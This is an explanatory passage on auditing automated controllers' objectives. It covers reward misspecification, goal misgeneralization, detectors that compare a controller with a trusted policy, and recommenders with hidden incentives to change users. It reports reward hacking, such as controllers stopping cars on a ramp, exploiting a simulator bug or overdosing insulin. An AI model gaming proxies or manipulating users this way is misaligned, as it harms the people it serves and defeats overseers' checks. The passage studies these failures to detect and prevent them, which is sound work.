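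Uber said it did "not recognise the figures" and called some of the claims "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It said that drivers see what they will earn before accepting a trip, and that its average weekly share had been stable for several years. The stable mean in the study supports the claim about the average. Uber also calculates its share differently from the researchers, by subtracting passenger discounts and outside fees. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reports Uber's statement that total UK driver earnings in early 2025 were higher than a year before. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if more drivers work or they work longer.

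Uber drivers spent more time waiting, which Uber does not pay for, but this does not show that its software gives little weight to that time. Waiting would also increase if Uber recruited many more drivers, as some drivers suspected, or if fewer passengers wanted rides. Binns and colleagues say that their study cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. The drivers studied were also volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and unhappy drivers may have been more likely to sign up.

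To estimate the software's weights, an auditor would need different records, showing which drivers were free near each passenger and which combinations of fare and pay the software could have offered. Without knowing those options, the auditor cannot write an inequality like Monday's. The existing records do show that Uber's share now varies from trip to trip and tends to be larger on expensive trips.

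### Many objectives can explain the same choices

Even complete logs may fit several objectives. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal, including one that gives zero reward for everything. They suggested picking the reward under which the observed policy most clearly beats the alternatives. This convention selects one candidate but gives no evidence that the system has that objective.

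Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every cost changes no decision. Other ambiguity comes from limited records. If the shortest route is always the most punctual, the logs fit any positive value of w. Observing the system's choices when the shortest route is not the most punctual can fix that.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that unknown errors in planning are harder to deal with. In their model, a planner p turns an agent's reward R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. Some planner can produce any given policy from any given reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. Observing the agent in more situations cannot eliminate every such pairing of planner and reward.

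The problem also arises in a less contrived form in the delivery example. Suppose the software does count a minute of lateness as 3 km, but its traffic forecasts predict only half the true delay. On Monday it expects the late route to be 5 minutes late, for a total of 115, and prefers it to the punctual route at 120. On Tuesday it compares 115 with 105 and picks the punctual route. These are the same choices as before, but now the stated policy is correct and the forecasts are at fault, so changing the weight would not correct the underlying error.

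Preferring the simplest explanation of a planner's decisions is not enough to identify its objective. A planner that competently minimizes cost behaves exactly like one that aims to maximize cost and always picks the worst option for that aim. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the two descriptions are about equally simple. An observer must assume something about what competent planning looks like to choose between them.

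Their result applies to an observer who has only behavior to go on, and they wrote mainly about inferring what humans want. An auditor of software can often test its competence separately from its priorities. Comparing predicted arrival times with actual ones would reveal the faulty forecasts. Giving the route solver problems with known weights and answers would show whether it finds the best plan under those weights. This is harder for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which may have no separate forecast or solver to test.

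The behavioral model need not be perfect, but errors in it can lead to wrong conclusions about the system's priorities. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced them. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that a mistake about which options were available can sometimes be catastrophic. That mistake is easy to make with delivery logs. If the planner chose a late route on Monday when the punctual one needed a van that was in the repair shop, the choice is not evidence of how much weight the planner gives to lateness.

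### Choosing situations that narrow the range

An auditor with a sandbox can construct choices that narrow the range of w. If w is known to lie between 0.5 and 2, the auditor could offer a punctual route of 112.5 km and a 100 km route that is 10 minutes late. Picking the late route would imply that w is below 1.25, and picking the other that it is above. Each such test halves the range, so four would reduce its width to less than 0.1. Testers use the same idea when they force an agent to choose between two objects.

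Amin and Singh (2016) prove a more general result in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an experimenter can freely change how actions lead from one situation to the next, a small (logarithmic) number of experiments can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, which no amount of data from a single fixed environment can guarantee. Real auditors have less freedom, but Amin and Singh also show that when only certain environments are available, repeatedly choosing the most informative one works nearly as well as the best possible selection.

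Some environments reveal much more about a system's priorities than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids that have the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A reward inferred from behavior in one grid works in both, but behavior in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause errors in the first. Similarly, if every route in a town crosses the toll bridge, a planner's choices there don't show how it weighs tolls. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives algorithms for choosing environments, with the first guarantees on how many demonstrations they need to learn a reward that carries over to new conditions.

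Added assumptions can narrow the range too. For example, the auditor might assume that the planner counts only distance, lateness, tolls and skipped parcels, because the documentation lists no other costs. The auditor should state such assumptions and report the whole range of weights that fits the decisions. A range of 0.5 to 2 km per minute is enough to contradict a policy of 3, so that finding doesn't require a more precise figure.

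### Checking that there is an objective to find

Inverse optimization will return weights for any set of decisions, even random ones. A measure of goal-directedness helps an auditor judge whether those weights reflect real priorities. The score developed by MacDermott and colleagues, illustrated earlier with the mouse and cheese, also works for route planners. If a planner takes the cheaper of two routes 55% of the time, and the best-fitting formula gives that route a 55% chance each time, the score is about 0.005 out of a possible 0.69. The formula predicts the planner's choices barely better than a coin flip would, so the auditor has little reason to rely on its weights.

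*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* takes a different approach. It considers two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other, and computes:

G(π) = (probability of π under the more goal-directed method) / (probability of π under the less goal-directed method)

For example, one method might draw a reward at random and find the best policy for it, while the other picks actions at random. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the policy serves some goal, even if the auditor doesn't yet know which. The ratio depends on which two methods the auditor chooses.

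A low score can also mean that a system is bad at its task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* therefore tests an agent's basic abilities first, then changes the layout of its environment without making the task harder. An auditor could change a route planner's environment in the same way by giving it a mirror image of the city, with the one-way streets and deadlines adjusted to match. A planner that minimizes distance and lateness should produce equally good routes in both versions. If the routes are much worse in the mirrored city, the planner has probably learned habits that suit the original map.

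The objective that best predicts a dispatch market's behavior may not belong to any single program. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* proposes modeling goal-directedness as something that can emerge from many interacting agents. Uber drivers' waiting times depend on the dispatch software, the pricing software and when drivers choose to work, so an auditor who infers a priority from those times must still find out which part of the system produced it.

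## Comparing a controller with a trusted one in simulation

A controller trained by reinforcement learning may have no separate forecast or solver to check, but an auditor who has its simulator can train more versions of it. Comparing weaker versions with stronger ones can expose a faulty proxy objective that would not be visible in any single version.

The auditor first writes two formulas that the simulator can compute, one for the proxy and one for the intended objective. The simulator can measure things that are hard to observe in real life, such as every driver's journey time. The auditor then trains a series of controllers on the proxy alone, from weak to strong, or asks the developer for copies saved at different stages of training. The auditor runs each controller in the simulator many times and records its average score on both formulas. The two scores should rise together if the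 proxy is sound, so it is evidence of goal misspecification if the intended score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The series should include controllers stronger than the one in use, because a weak controller may be harmless only because it has not found the harmful strategy.

### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the founding experiment of this kind, which used four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the controller sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among cars that follow a standard model of human driving. In the epidemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the controller receives each day's test results and can tighten, relax or keep the current social-distancing rules, which have five levels. In the glucose simulator, the controller decides every five minutes how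 much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

The researchers wrote nine proxies for these tasks, which used the wrong weights, measured the wrong quantities or had too narrow a scope. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

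| Simulator | Intended objective | Fault in the proxy | Did the intended score fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
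| Epidemic | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Health cost given too little weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Game | Points, with smooth movement | Smoothness given too little weight | No | No |
| Game | Same | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Low expected cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to misaligned controllers. In four of those cases, the intended score dropped sharply at a certain network size and the controller's behavior became qualitatively different, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the epidemic simulation, for example, the larger network tightened restrictions much earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger network scored well on the proxy. But strict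 rules when few people seem ill could cause public unrest, which the proxy did not count. These shifts were hard to predict from the results of smaller networks, so an auditor cannot safely extrapolate from the controllers tested to a stronger one.

An auditor who varies only the size of the network could miss problems that appear when capability increases in other ways. The game proxy that gave smoothness too little weight seemed harmless when the researchers varied network size, but when they trained an agent on it for longer, the intended score rose at first and then fell. In the traffic simulation, letting the controller adjust acceleration more finely lowered the intended score but left the proxy score about the same.

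Some of the strange behavior came from the simulator. When agents were penalized for shooting, larger networks shot less but survived longer, and they earned points by passing checkpoints, so the proxy worked well. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. An auditor who finds such a strategy should check whether it would work outside the simulator before reporting it as a danger.

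The glucose result depends on whose objective the auditor adopts. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar more, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so about 4,200 extra units cost as much as one visit. At those prices the larger network's treatment was more expensive overall, which makes it misaligned for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same simulator, but with health as the intended objective and a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin. Optimizing the proxy did harm in that version too.

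### Why a well-correlated proxy can fail

In the merging-traffic task, cars on a ramp try to join a highway, and the controller drives some of them. The intended objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars.

Suppose 20 cars are covering 3 km at 25 m/s. The mean speed is 25 m/s and each trip takes 120 seconds. If the controller stops 2 cars on the ramp, the other 18 no longer have to slow down to let them in, and can drive at 30 m/s. The mean speed becomes:

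(18 × 30 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 27 m/s

The proxy has improved by 8%, but two cars never arrive. After an hour, the average travel time is (18 × 100 + 2 × 3,600) / 20 = 450 seconds and still growing. Stopping three cars would still give a mean speed of 25.5 m/s, which is higher than if every car merged. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, cars controlled by smaller networks merged and slowed the highway traffic slightly, while cars controlled by larger networks stopped on the ramp.

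Average speed still looks like a sensible proxy for trip time because it works in ordinary traffic. The 3 km trip takes 150 seconds at 20 m/s, 120 seconds at 25 m/s and 100 seconds at 30 m/s, so faster traffic means a shorter trip. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so records of their driving contain almost no cases in which average speed and trip time conflict.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a definition. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, which plays the part of the trusted policy. Let R be the intended reward for an action in a given situation, and P the proxy reward. P is a correlated proxy if:

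r = average of [ (P − mean of P) / σ(P) × (R − mean of R) / σ(R) ] > 0

The averages and standard deviations, σ, are taken over the situations and actions that the trusted policy produces. Reward hacking means that a policy optimized for a correlated proxy earns less intended reward than the trusted policy. This definition excludes measures that were never related to the goal. The trusted policy's intended reward is also a practical threshold, because a company whose new controller earns less would have done better to keep the old one.

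Average speed is a correlated proxy under human-like driving. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained a controller to maximize it, the controller scored about 25 times worse on the intended objective than the human-like drivers did.

Pan and colleagues also measured correlations, but between the total scores of 30 runs by their own learned policies. Most were strongly positive, even for some proxies that led to misalignment, though they were lower after training than near the start. The exception was average speed in merging traffic, which had a negative correlation. The two papers calculate correlation differently, but their results for this proxy suggest that it depends heavily on which controller is driving. If an auditor finds a high correlation in a company's records, the proxy suits the behavior in those records, but they may not include what a stronger controller would do.

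### Detecting a problem without the intended score

Sometimes nobody can compute the intended score, even in a simulator. Pan and colleagues therefore built Polynomaly, a benchmark in which a detector must identify problematic controllers by comparing them with a trusted policy. They defined the trusted policy as one whose results people had verified as acceptable, though not the best possible. In practice they used small or medium-sized networks, which had done reasonably well without exploiting the proxy.

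The detector lets the unknown controller run. At regular intervals it takes the situation the controller has reached and works out how likely each policy would be to take each action there. It then computes the distance between the two sets of probabilities. One measure they used is the Hellinger distance:

H = ½ × sum over actions of (√p − √q)²

Here p is the unknown controller's probability of an action and q is the trusted policy's. Suppose a car can only accelerate or brake. The unknown controller accelerates with probability 0.8 and the trusted policy with probability 0.1, so they brake with probabilities 0.2 and 0.9. Then:

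H = ½ × [ (√0.8 − √0.1)² + (√0.2 − √0.9)² ] = ½ × (0.334 + 0.251) ≈ 0.29

The distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two policies never take the same action. Many textbooks take the square root of this quantity, which would give 0.54. The detector combines the distances from a whole run by taking their mean or their range (largest minus smallest).

The researchers scored the detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic controller a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%. The first column of results uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities.

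| Task | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed replaces commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck traffic, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

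Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The range was the best detector on the epidemic task, possibly because a controller that tightens the rules early differs from the trusted policy on only a few decisive days, and averaging would dilute those differences. But an auditor examining an unfamiliar system would not know beforehand which detector to trust.

The scores are also imprecise because the benchmark contains only 74 controllers across the five tasks. The first task has 7 problematic controllers and 3 acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes the AUC by almost 5 points. One researcher labeled the controllers according to their intended scores and left out the ambiguous ones, which are likely to be the hardest to classify.

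Another weakness is that the method relies on what the trusted policy would do in situations that the unknown controller created. A trusted driving policy that never stops on a ramp may have had no training in what to do after standing there for ten minutes, so its action probabilities in that situation may be uninformative.

### Comparing situations instead of actions

Small differences in action can add up to very different outcomes. Suppose a controller decides at each step whether to keep a pump running, and nobody restarts the pump once it is off. The trusted policy turns it off with probability 0.1% per step, and the new controller with probability 2%. While the pump is running, the Hellinger distance between their actions is only 0.006. After 100 steps, the pump is off in about 10% of the trusted policy's runs and 87% of the new controller's. The Hellinger distance between the two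 distributions of the pump's state is then 0.37.

In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy whose actions stayed close to the trusted policy's. It tended to give only slightly less insulin each time, but the patient's typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare policies by their occupancy measures, meaning the share of time a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less.

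Chatbot developers commonly train a new model with a penalty for acting differently from an earlier one. When a model gives one reply to one prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent, because the reply does not affect which prompt comes next. They differ for controllers, because a controller's actions change the situations it faces.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for the comparison of situations:

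(gain in intended score) / σ(R) ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in proxy score) / σ(P) − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

The gains are relative to the trusted policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's occupancy, meaning its share of time in each situation and action, is from the trusted policy's. For each combination of situation and action, the new policy's share is squared and divided by the trusted policy's share. χ² is the sum of these results minus 1.

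Suppose r is 0.8 and a car is stopped on the ramp 1% of the time under the trusted policy and 2% under the new one, with no other differences. Then χ² is about 0.01, and the intended score is guaranteed to improve if the proxy gains more than 0.06 standard deviations. If the new policy stops the car 50% of the time, χ² is about 24, and the proxy would have to gain almost 3 standard deviations for the same guarantee. The guarantee does not apply if the new policy enters situations that the trusted policy never does. To estimate r, an auditor only needs to measure the intended objective under the trusted policy, which may be possible with past records.

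No such guarantee exists for a broad family of penalties on differences in actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any of these penalties, there is a case in which the penalized proxy score improves while the intended score falls.

They also compared the two approaches by training controllers on faulty proxies, with a penalty for departing from the trusted policy. The table gives scores on the intended objective, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Scores closer to zero are better.

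| Controller | Merging traffic | Epidemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on different actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on different occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the intended objective | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the epidemic and glucose tasks, penalizing a controller for taking different actions from the trusted policy prevented the disaster but did not improve on that policy. Penalizing differences in occupancy instead produced controllers that outperformed it. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers chose using the intended score. A developer who could not measure that score would have to choose the strength some other way.

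This experiment tested prevention, but its method could also be used for detection. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the two policies had produced a given situation and action. Its output estimates how much more often the new policy produces that combination than the trusted one does. An auditor could look for the situations with the highest outputs, such as a car standing still on a ramp. This would require only records of what each policy did, whereas Pan and colleagues' detectors need the action probabilities of both.

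### Telling harmful differences from harmless ones

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors that work from records alone. Each detector learns from normal runs, recorded as sequences of situations, actions and rewards. The benchmark then introduces faults into the readings, the timing, the controller's actions or the way the environment responds, and the detector rates how abnormal each step looks. None of these faults is a wrong objective. A controller that reliably pursues the wrong objective would look normal to a detector trained on that controller's own runs, so an auditor looking for misalignment should train the detector on runs of a trusted policy instead.

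Even then, some of the differences a detector finds are improvements. The controllers in the table above that were trained on the intended objective also behave differently from the trusted policy, so a good detector might flag them.

One response to a difference between the controllers is to estimate how much harm it could do. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a way to train a controller to do as well as possible under the worst intended reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. In tests that included the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators, this approach achieved the best worst-case results while staying competitive on the ordinary intended score. Training with an ensemble of candidate rewards was not enough by itself. An auditor could apply the same worst-case calculation to an existing controller to help distinguish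 departures that are harmless under any plausible objective from those that might be disastrous.

Another response is to have people judge the differences. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes showing a person one run by the controller trained on the proxy and one by a trusted policy, and asking which is better. If the person's answer contradicts the proxy, the method learns a correction to the reward, mainly by lowering what the proxy awards for the worse run. Where they agree, it tries to leave the reward unchanged. It then trains a new controller on the corrected reward and repeats the comparison. An auditor can also use the correction to see which events the proxy overvalues.

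On benchmarks that include Pan and colleagues' simulators, this method matched or beat every alternative that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons to train good controllers. The trusted policy did not have to perform well itself. However, the experiments used simulated judges, who chose between runs according to a formula:

probability of preferring run 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of run 1 − score of run 2))

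Such a judge picks the better run 88% of the time when the gap is 2 points, and more than 99% of the time when it is 5 points. Real people may do worse when the harm is hard to see, for example when a video shows fast-moving highway traffic but leaves out the ramp.

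## Building test environments that separate the intended goal from its substitutes

Training scores cannot reveal goal misgeneralization, so an auditor has to build environments where the learned and intended goals lead to different actions.

The first step is to list everything that always accompanied the intended goal in training. Suppose a cooling controller should respond to hot server aisles, but in training the aisles got hot only in the afternoon, when the servers were also busy. The controller may have learned to respond to the heat, the time of day or the server load. The auditor could simulate a hot aisle at night with idle servers, as might happen if something blocked a vent. If the fans speed up, the controller responds to heat. If they don't, the auditor can simulate a cool afternoon with idle servers, then a cool night with busy ones, to find out which substitute the controller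 follows.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect systems to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often during training. An auditor with a long list of possible substitutes can test those kinds first.

### Coins, corners and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments to demonstrate the problem. They trained neural networks to play simple video games with randomly generated levels, then changed one feature of the levels.

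| Game | What went together in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin and the right-hand end of the level | Coin in a random place | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| CoinRun | Moving right and reaching the end wall | A wall the agent can pass through | Kept moving right in all 114 cases |
| Maze | The cheese and the top-right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
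| Maze | The color yellow and the shape of a line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and chests | Collecting keys and opening more chests | Twice as many keys as chests, instead of half as many | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the last game only chests earned a reward, and each chest needed one key, so half the keys in the test were useless. The agent sometimes even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying.

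An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues measured how often by making the coin invisible. The CoinRun agent missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, so it was not ignoring the coin completely. Auditors need a similar baseline to interpret a success rate. If an agent that cannot see the coin collects it in 40% of levels, a 45% success rate is weak evidence that another agent is looking for the coin.

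A little variety in training can be enough to prevent the problem. CoinRun agents did much better when coins were placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them everywhere. But in the maze, agents kept relying on location until the area that could contain the cheese was quite large. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a developer who varied the training environment varied it enough.

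### Telling a wrong goal from lost competence

An agent that fails in a new environment may be pursuing a different goal, or it may no longer know what to do. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path. One treats the path as an imperfect attempt to reach some particular square. The other treats it as a set of fixed reactions to whatever is directly in front of the agent. If both explanations start out equally likely, then:

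probability of a goal = P(path | some goal) / [ P(path | some goal) + P(path | fixed reactions) ]

The method was tested on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, and 0.07 to paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

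A simpler approach is to count competence failures and goal failures separately. In CoinRun, dying or getting stuck indicates lost competence, while reaching the end without the coin indicates a wrong goal. Similarly, if a delivery company moves its depot, a planner that sends vans efficiently to the old address has a wrong goal, but one whose vans drive in circles has lost its competence.

### Offering a choice of two objects

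In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) turned the choice between a gem and a line into a systematic method. They trained 298 agents to find an object in an 8-by-8 maze, with 1 point for reaching it and a loss of 0.1 for every other move. There were 12 possible objects, each black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring. Agents trained on one object for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second for 3 million more. Some mazes contained a distractor that earned nothing.

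For the test, the researchers added the color green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. They ran each agent 100 times with each pair and recorded how often it reached each object first or reached neither within 200 steps.

They summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, a system for rating chess players. Every object gets a score V, and:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

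Reaching neither object counts as a third competitor, with a score of 0.

Suppose an agent faces a cross and a diamond, and reaches the cross in 60 trials, the diamond in 20 and neither in 20. It reaches the cross three times as often as neither, so the cross scores 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191. It reaches the diamond as often as neither, so the diamond scores 0. The agent then faces a diamond and a ring, and reaches the diamond in 40 trials, the ring in 20 and neither in 40. It reaches the ring half as often as neither, so the ring scores 400 × log₁₀(0.5), or about −120.

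The tester can now predict a choice that the agent has not yet faced. The cross scores 311 more than the ring, so the agent should choose it over the ring about 86% of the time. If the agent usually picks the ring instead, these scores do not describe its choices well. With hundreds of pairs, an algorithm finds the scores that best fit all the choices.

Brown and Young checked this by fitting scores to three-quarters of each agent's pairs and predicting the rest. With near-ties excluded, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each agent's choices therefore mostly followed one consistent ranking, though its training didn't require one. This makes it reasonable to describe the agents as having preferences, at least in these mazes, though these may not be the intended preferences.

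Goals from early training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new one. Training on a red cross after a red diamond strengthened the agent's preference for red, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross.

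Brown and Young explain both effects with a model of how training changes the value of each color and shape. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape, and training raises both equally until the object's value is 2.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
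| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the first stage, a red cross is already worth 1 because it is red, so training adds only 0.5 to each of its features. The second stage does not lower the value of diamonds. The full model also allows agents to learn some features faster than others. It correctly identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last training goal.

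An auditor should therefore ask for a system's whole training history. A dispatch system trained to minimize distance and later retrained to minimize lateness might still favor short routes when the two goals conflict. How strongly early goals persist in such systems is unknown, because Brown and Young tested only mazes, used one kind of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent once.

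### Searching for revealing environments automatically

An auditor may not think of every substitute, but a program can search for environments in which a system does badly. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, search for high regret:

regret = (best average reward any policy could earn there) − (average reward this policy earns there)

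Suppose a mouse has learned to go to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere and worth 1 point, the mouse's regret is 1. If the cheese is in the corner, its regret is 0. If walls make the cheese unreachable, its regret is also 0, because no policy could do better. A search for low rewards would waste time on these unsolvable mazes.

In the most flexible method the researchers tested, a program generates random mazes, runs the mouse in them and keeps those with the highest regret. It then makes small edits to these mazes and repeats the process, while the mouse trains on the mazes the program finds. The aim is to minimize worst-case regret, which is what "minimax" refers to. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close enough to this aim cannot do much worse than the best policy after deployment, as long as the search covers the environments the policy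 will meet there.

They compared this with ordinary training on random levels, varying the share of levels that separated the intended goal from its substitute. For ordinary training to work, that share had to be about 10% in two tasks and 1% in a third. When the editing method could calculate the best possible reward exactly, it worked in all three tasks at every share they tried, down to 1 in 100,000. When it had to estimate that reward from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on a version of keys and chests. High rewards are hard to achieve by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates were unreliable.

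Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the search to train agents on their failures, but an auditor could also run it on a frozen policy to list the environments where that policy does badly. The auditor would then have to examine each one, because both a wrong goal and lost competence produce high regret. If the search finds nothing, the policy may still fail in environments that the generator cannot produce. An auditor should also use a different generator from the developer's, since the policy may have learned to handle only the kinds of environment it trained on.

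### Testing for a hidden incentive to change users

A recommender system, which chooses articles or videos for people, can better predict what they will click by learning what they like or by changing them so that they become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces "unit tests", small problems that show whether a training method leads a system to exploit this kind of influence.

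In one test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. The program is set to maximize only its present reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances, as a recommender might show a user a less suitable article today to make that user more predictable tomorrow.

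Simple learning programs passed this test but often failed it when combined with population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Copies that cooperate tend to earn more over time, so this process selects them even though no single copy is optimizing for future reward.

Even without any such selection, Q-learning failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The program was set to ignore future rewards (γ = 0), but it usually repeated its last choice. It therefore mostly received a reward of 0 when it cooperated and −0.5 when it defected, which made cooperation look better than it was. Auditors should test whether a system's behavior ignores future rewards, even when its settings are meant to ensure that.

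Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. The researchers ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using the same random numbers in both. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of users and their interests faster. At accuracies above 60%, recommenders trained this way caused larger changes than equally accurate ones trained without it.

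This is a counterfactual test for emergent strategic behavior, because only the training method differs between the two sets of trials. It shows that a training method can encourage a system to exploit its influence on people even when the stated objective stays the same. But the simulation had that influence built in, so the result does not show how much real recommenders change their users.

They also tried moving each program between copies of the environment, so that a different program would benefit from the changes it made. This almost eliminated cooperation in most versions of the unit tests, which suggests that the programs had kept cooperating because they benefited from their own changes. Moving the programs did not work well in the news simulation.

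In 2022 the computer scientists Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and others developed a way to estimate, before a recommender goes live, how it would shift users' preferences. They used past interactions to model how those preferences change. In simulations, recommenders that they trained to avoid unwanted shifts still kept users engaged.

### Reading the policy itself

Several goals may fit the same behavior, as with the delivery planner's choices. Examining a policy's internal workings can provide further evidence.

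In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese only in the top-right part of the maze. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the fork in the path, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. The network therefore seems to pursue different goals in different situations, so a test in only a few mazes could be misleading.

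About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 rough maps of the maze. The researchers found 11 in which high values marked the position of the cheese. Raising just one of the 32,768 values at that stage often made the network go to the matching place in the maze instead of to the real cheese.

Replacing the 11 maps with those from another maze changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. This is good evidence that the network uses these maps to find the cheese. But moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than editing the maps, so other parts of the network must also track it. An auditor could learn from the maps how the network pursues one of its goals, but could not rule out other goals by studying them.

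*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent had no built-in model for predicting the effects of its moves. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict where the agent would later push each box from its internal activity. These did far better than classifiers that saw only the board, so the agent represents its future pushes internally. The predicted pushes formed routes from boxes to targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The researchers could steer the agent's behavior by altering the plans inside the network.

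This shows that an agent can learn to plan without being instructed to. The result is little evidence of which goal the agent has, because planning could serve many goals. It is more relevant to emergent strategic behavior, since a pricing program that learned to plan this way might be able to take a rival's future reactions into account. To look for that, an auditor would have to guess which future events the program represents, as Bush and colleagues did with the boxes.

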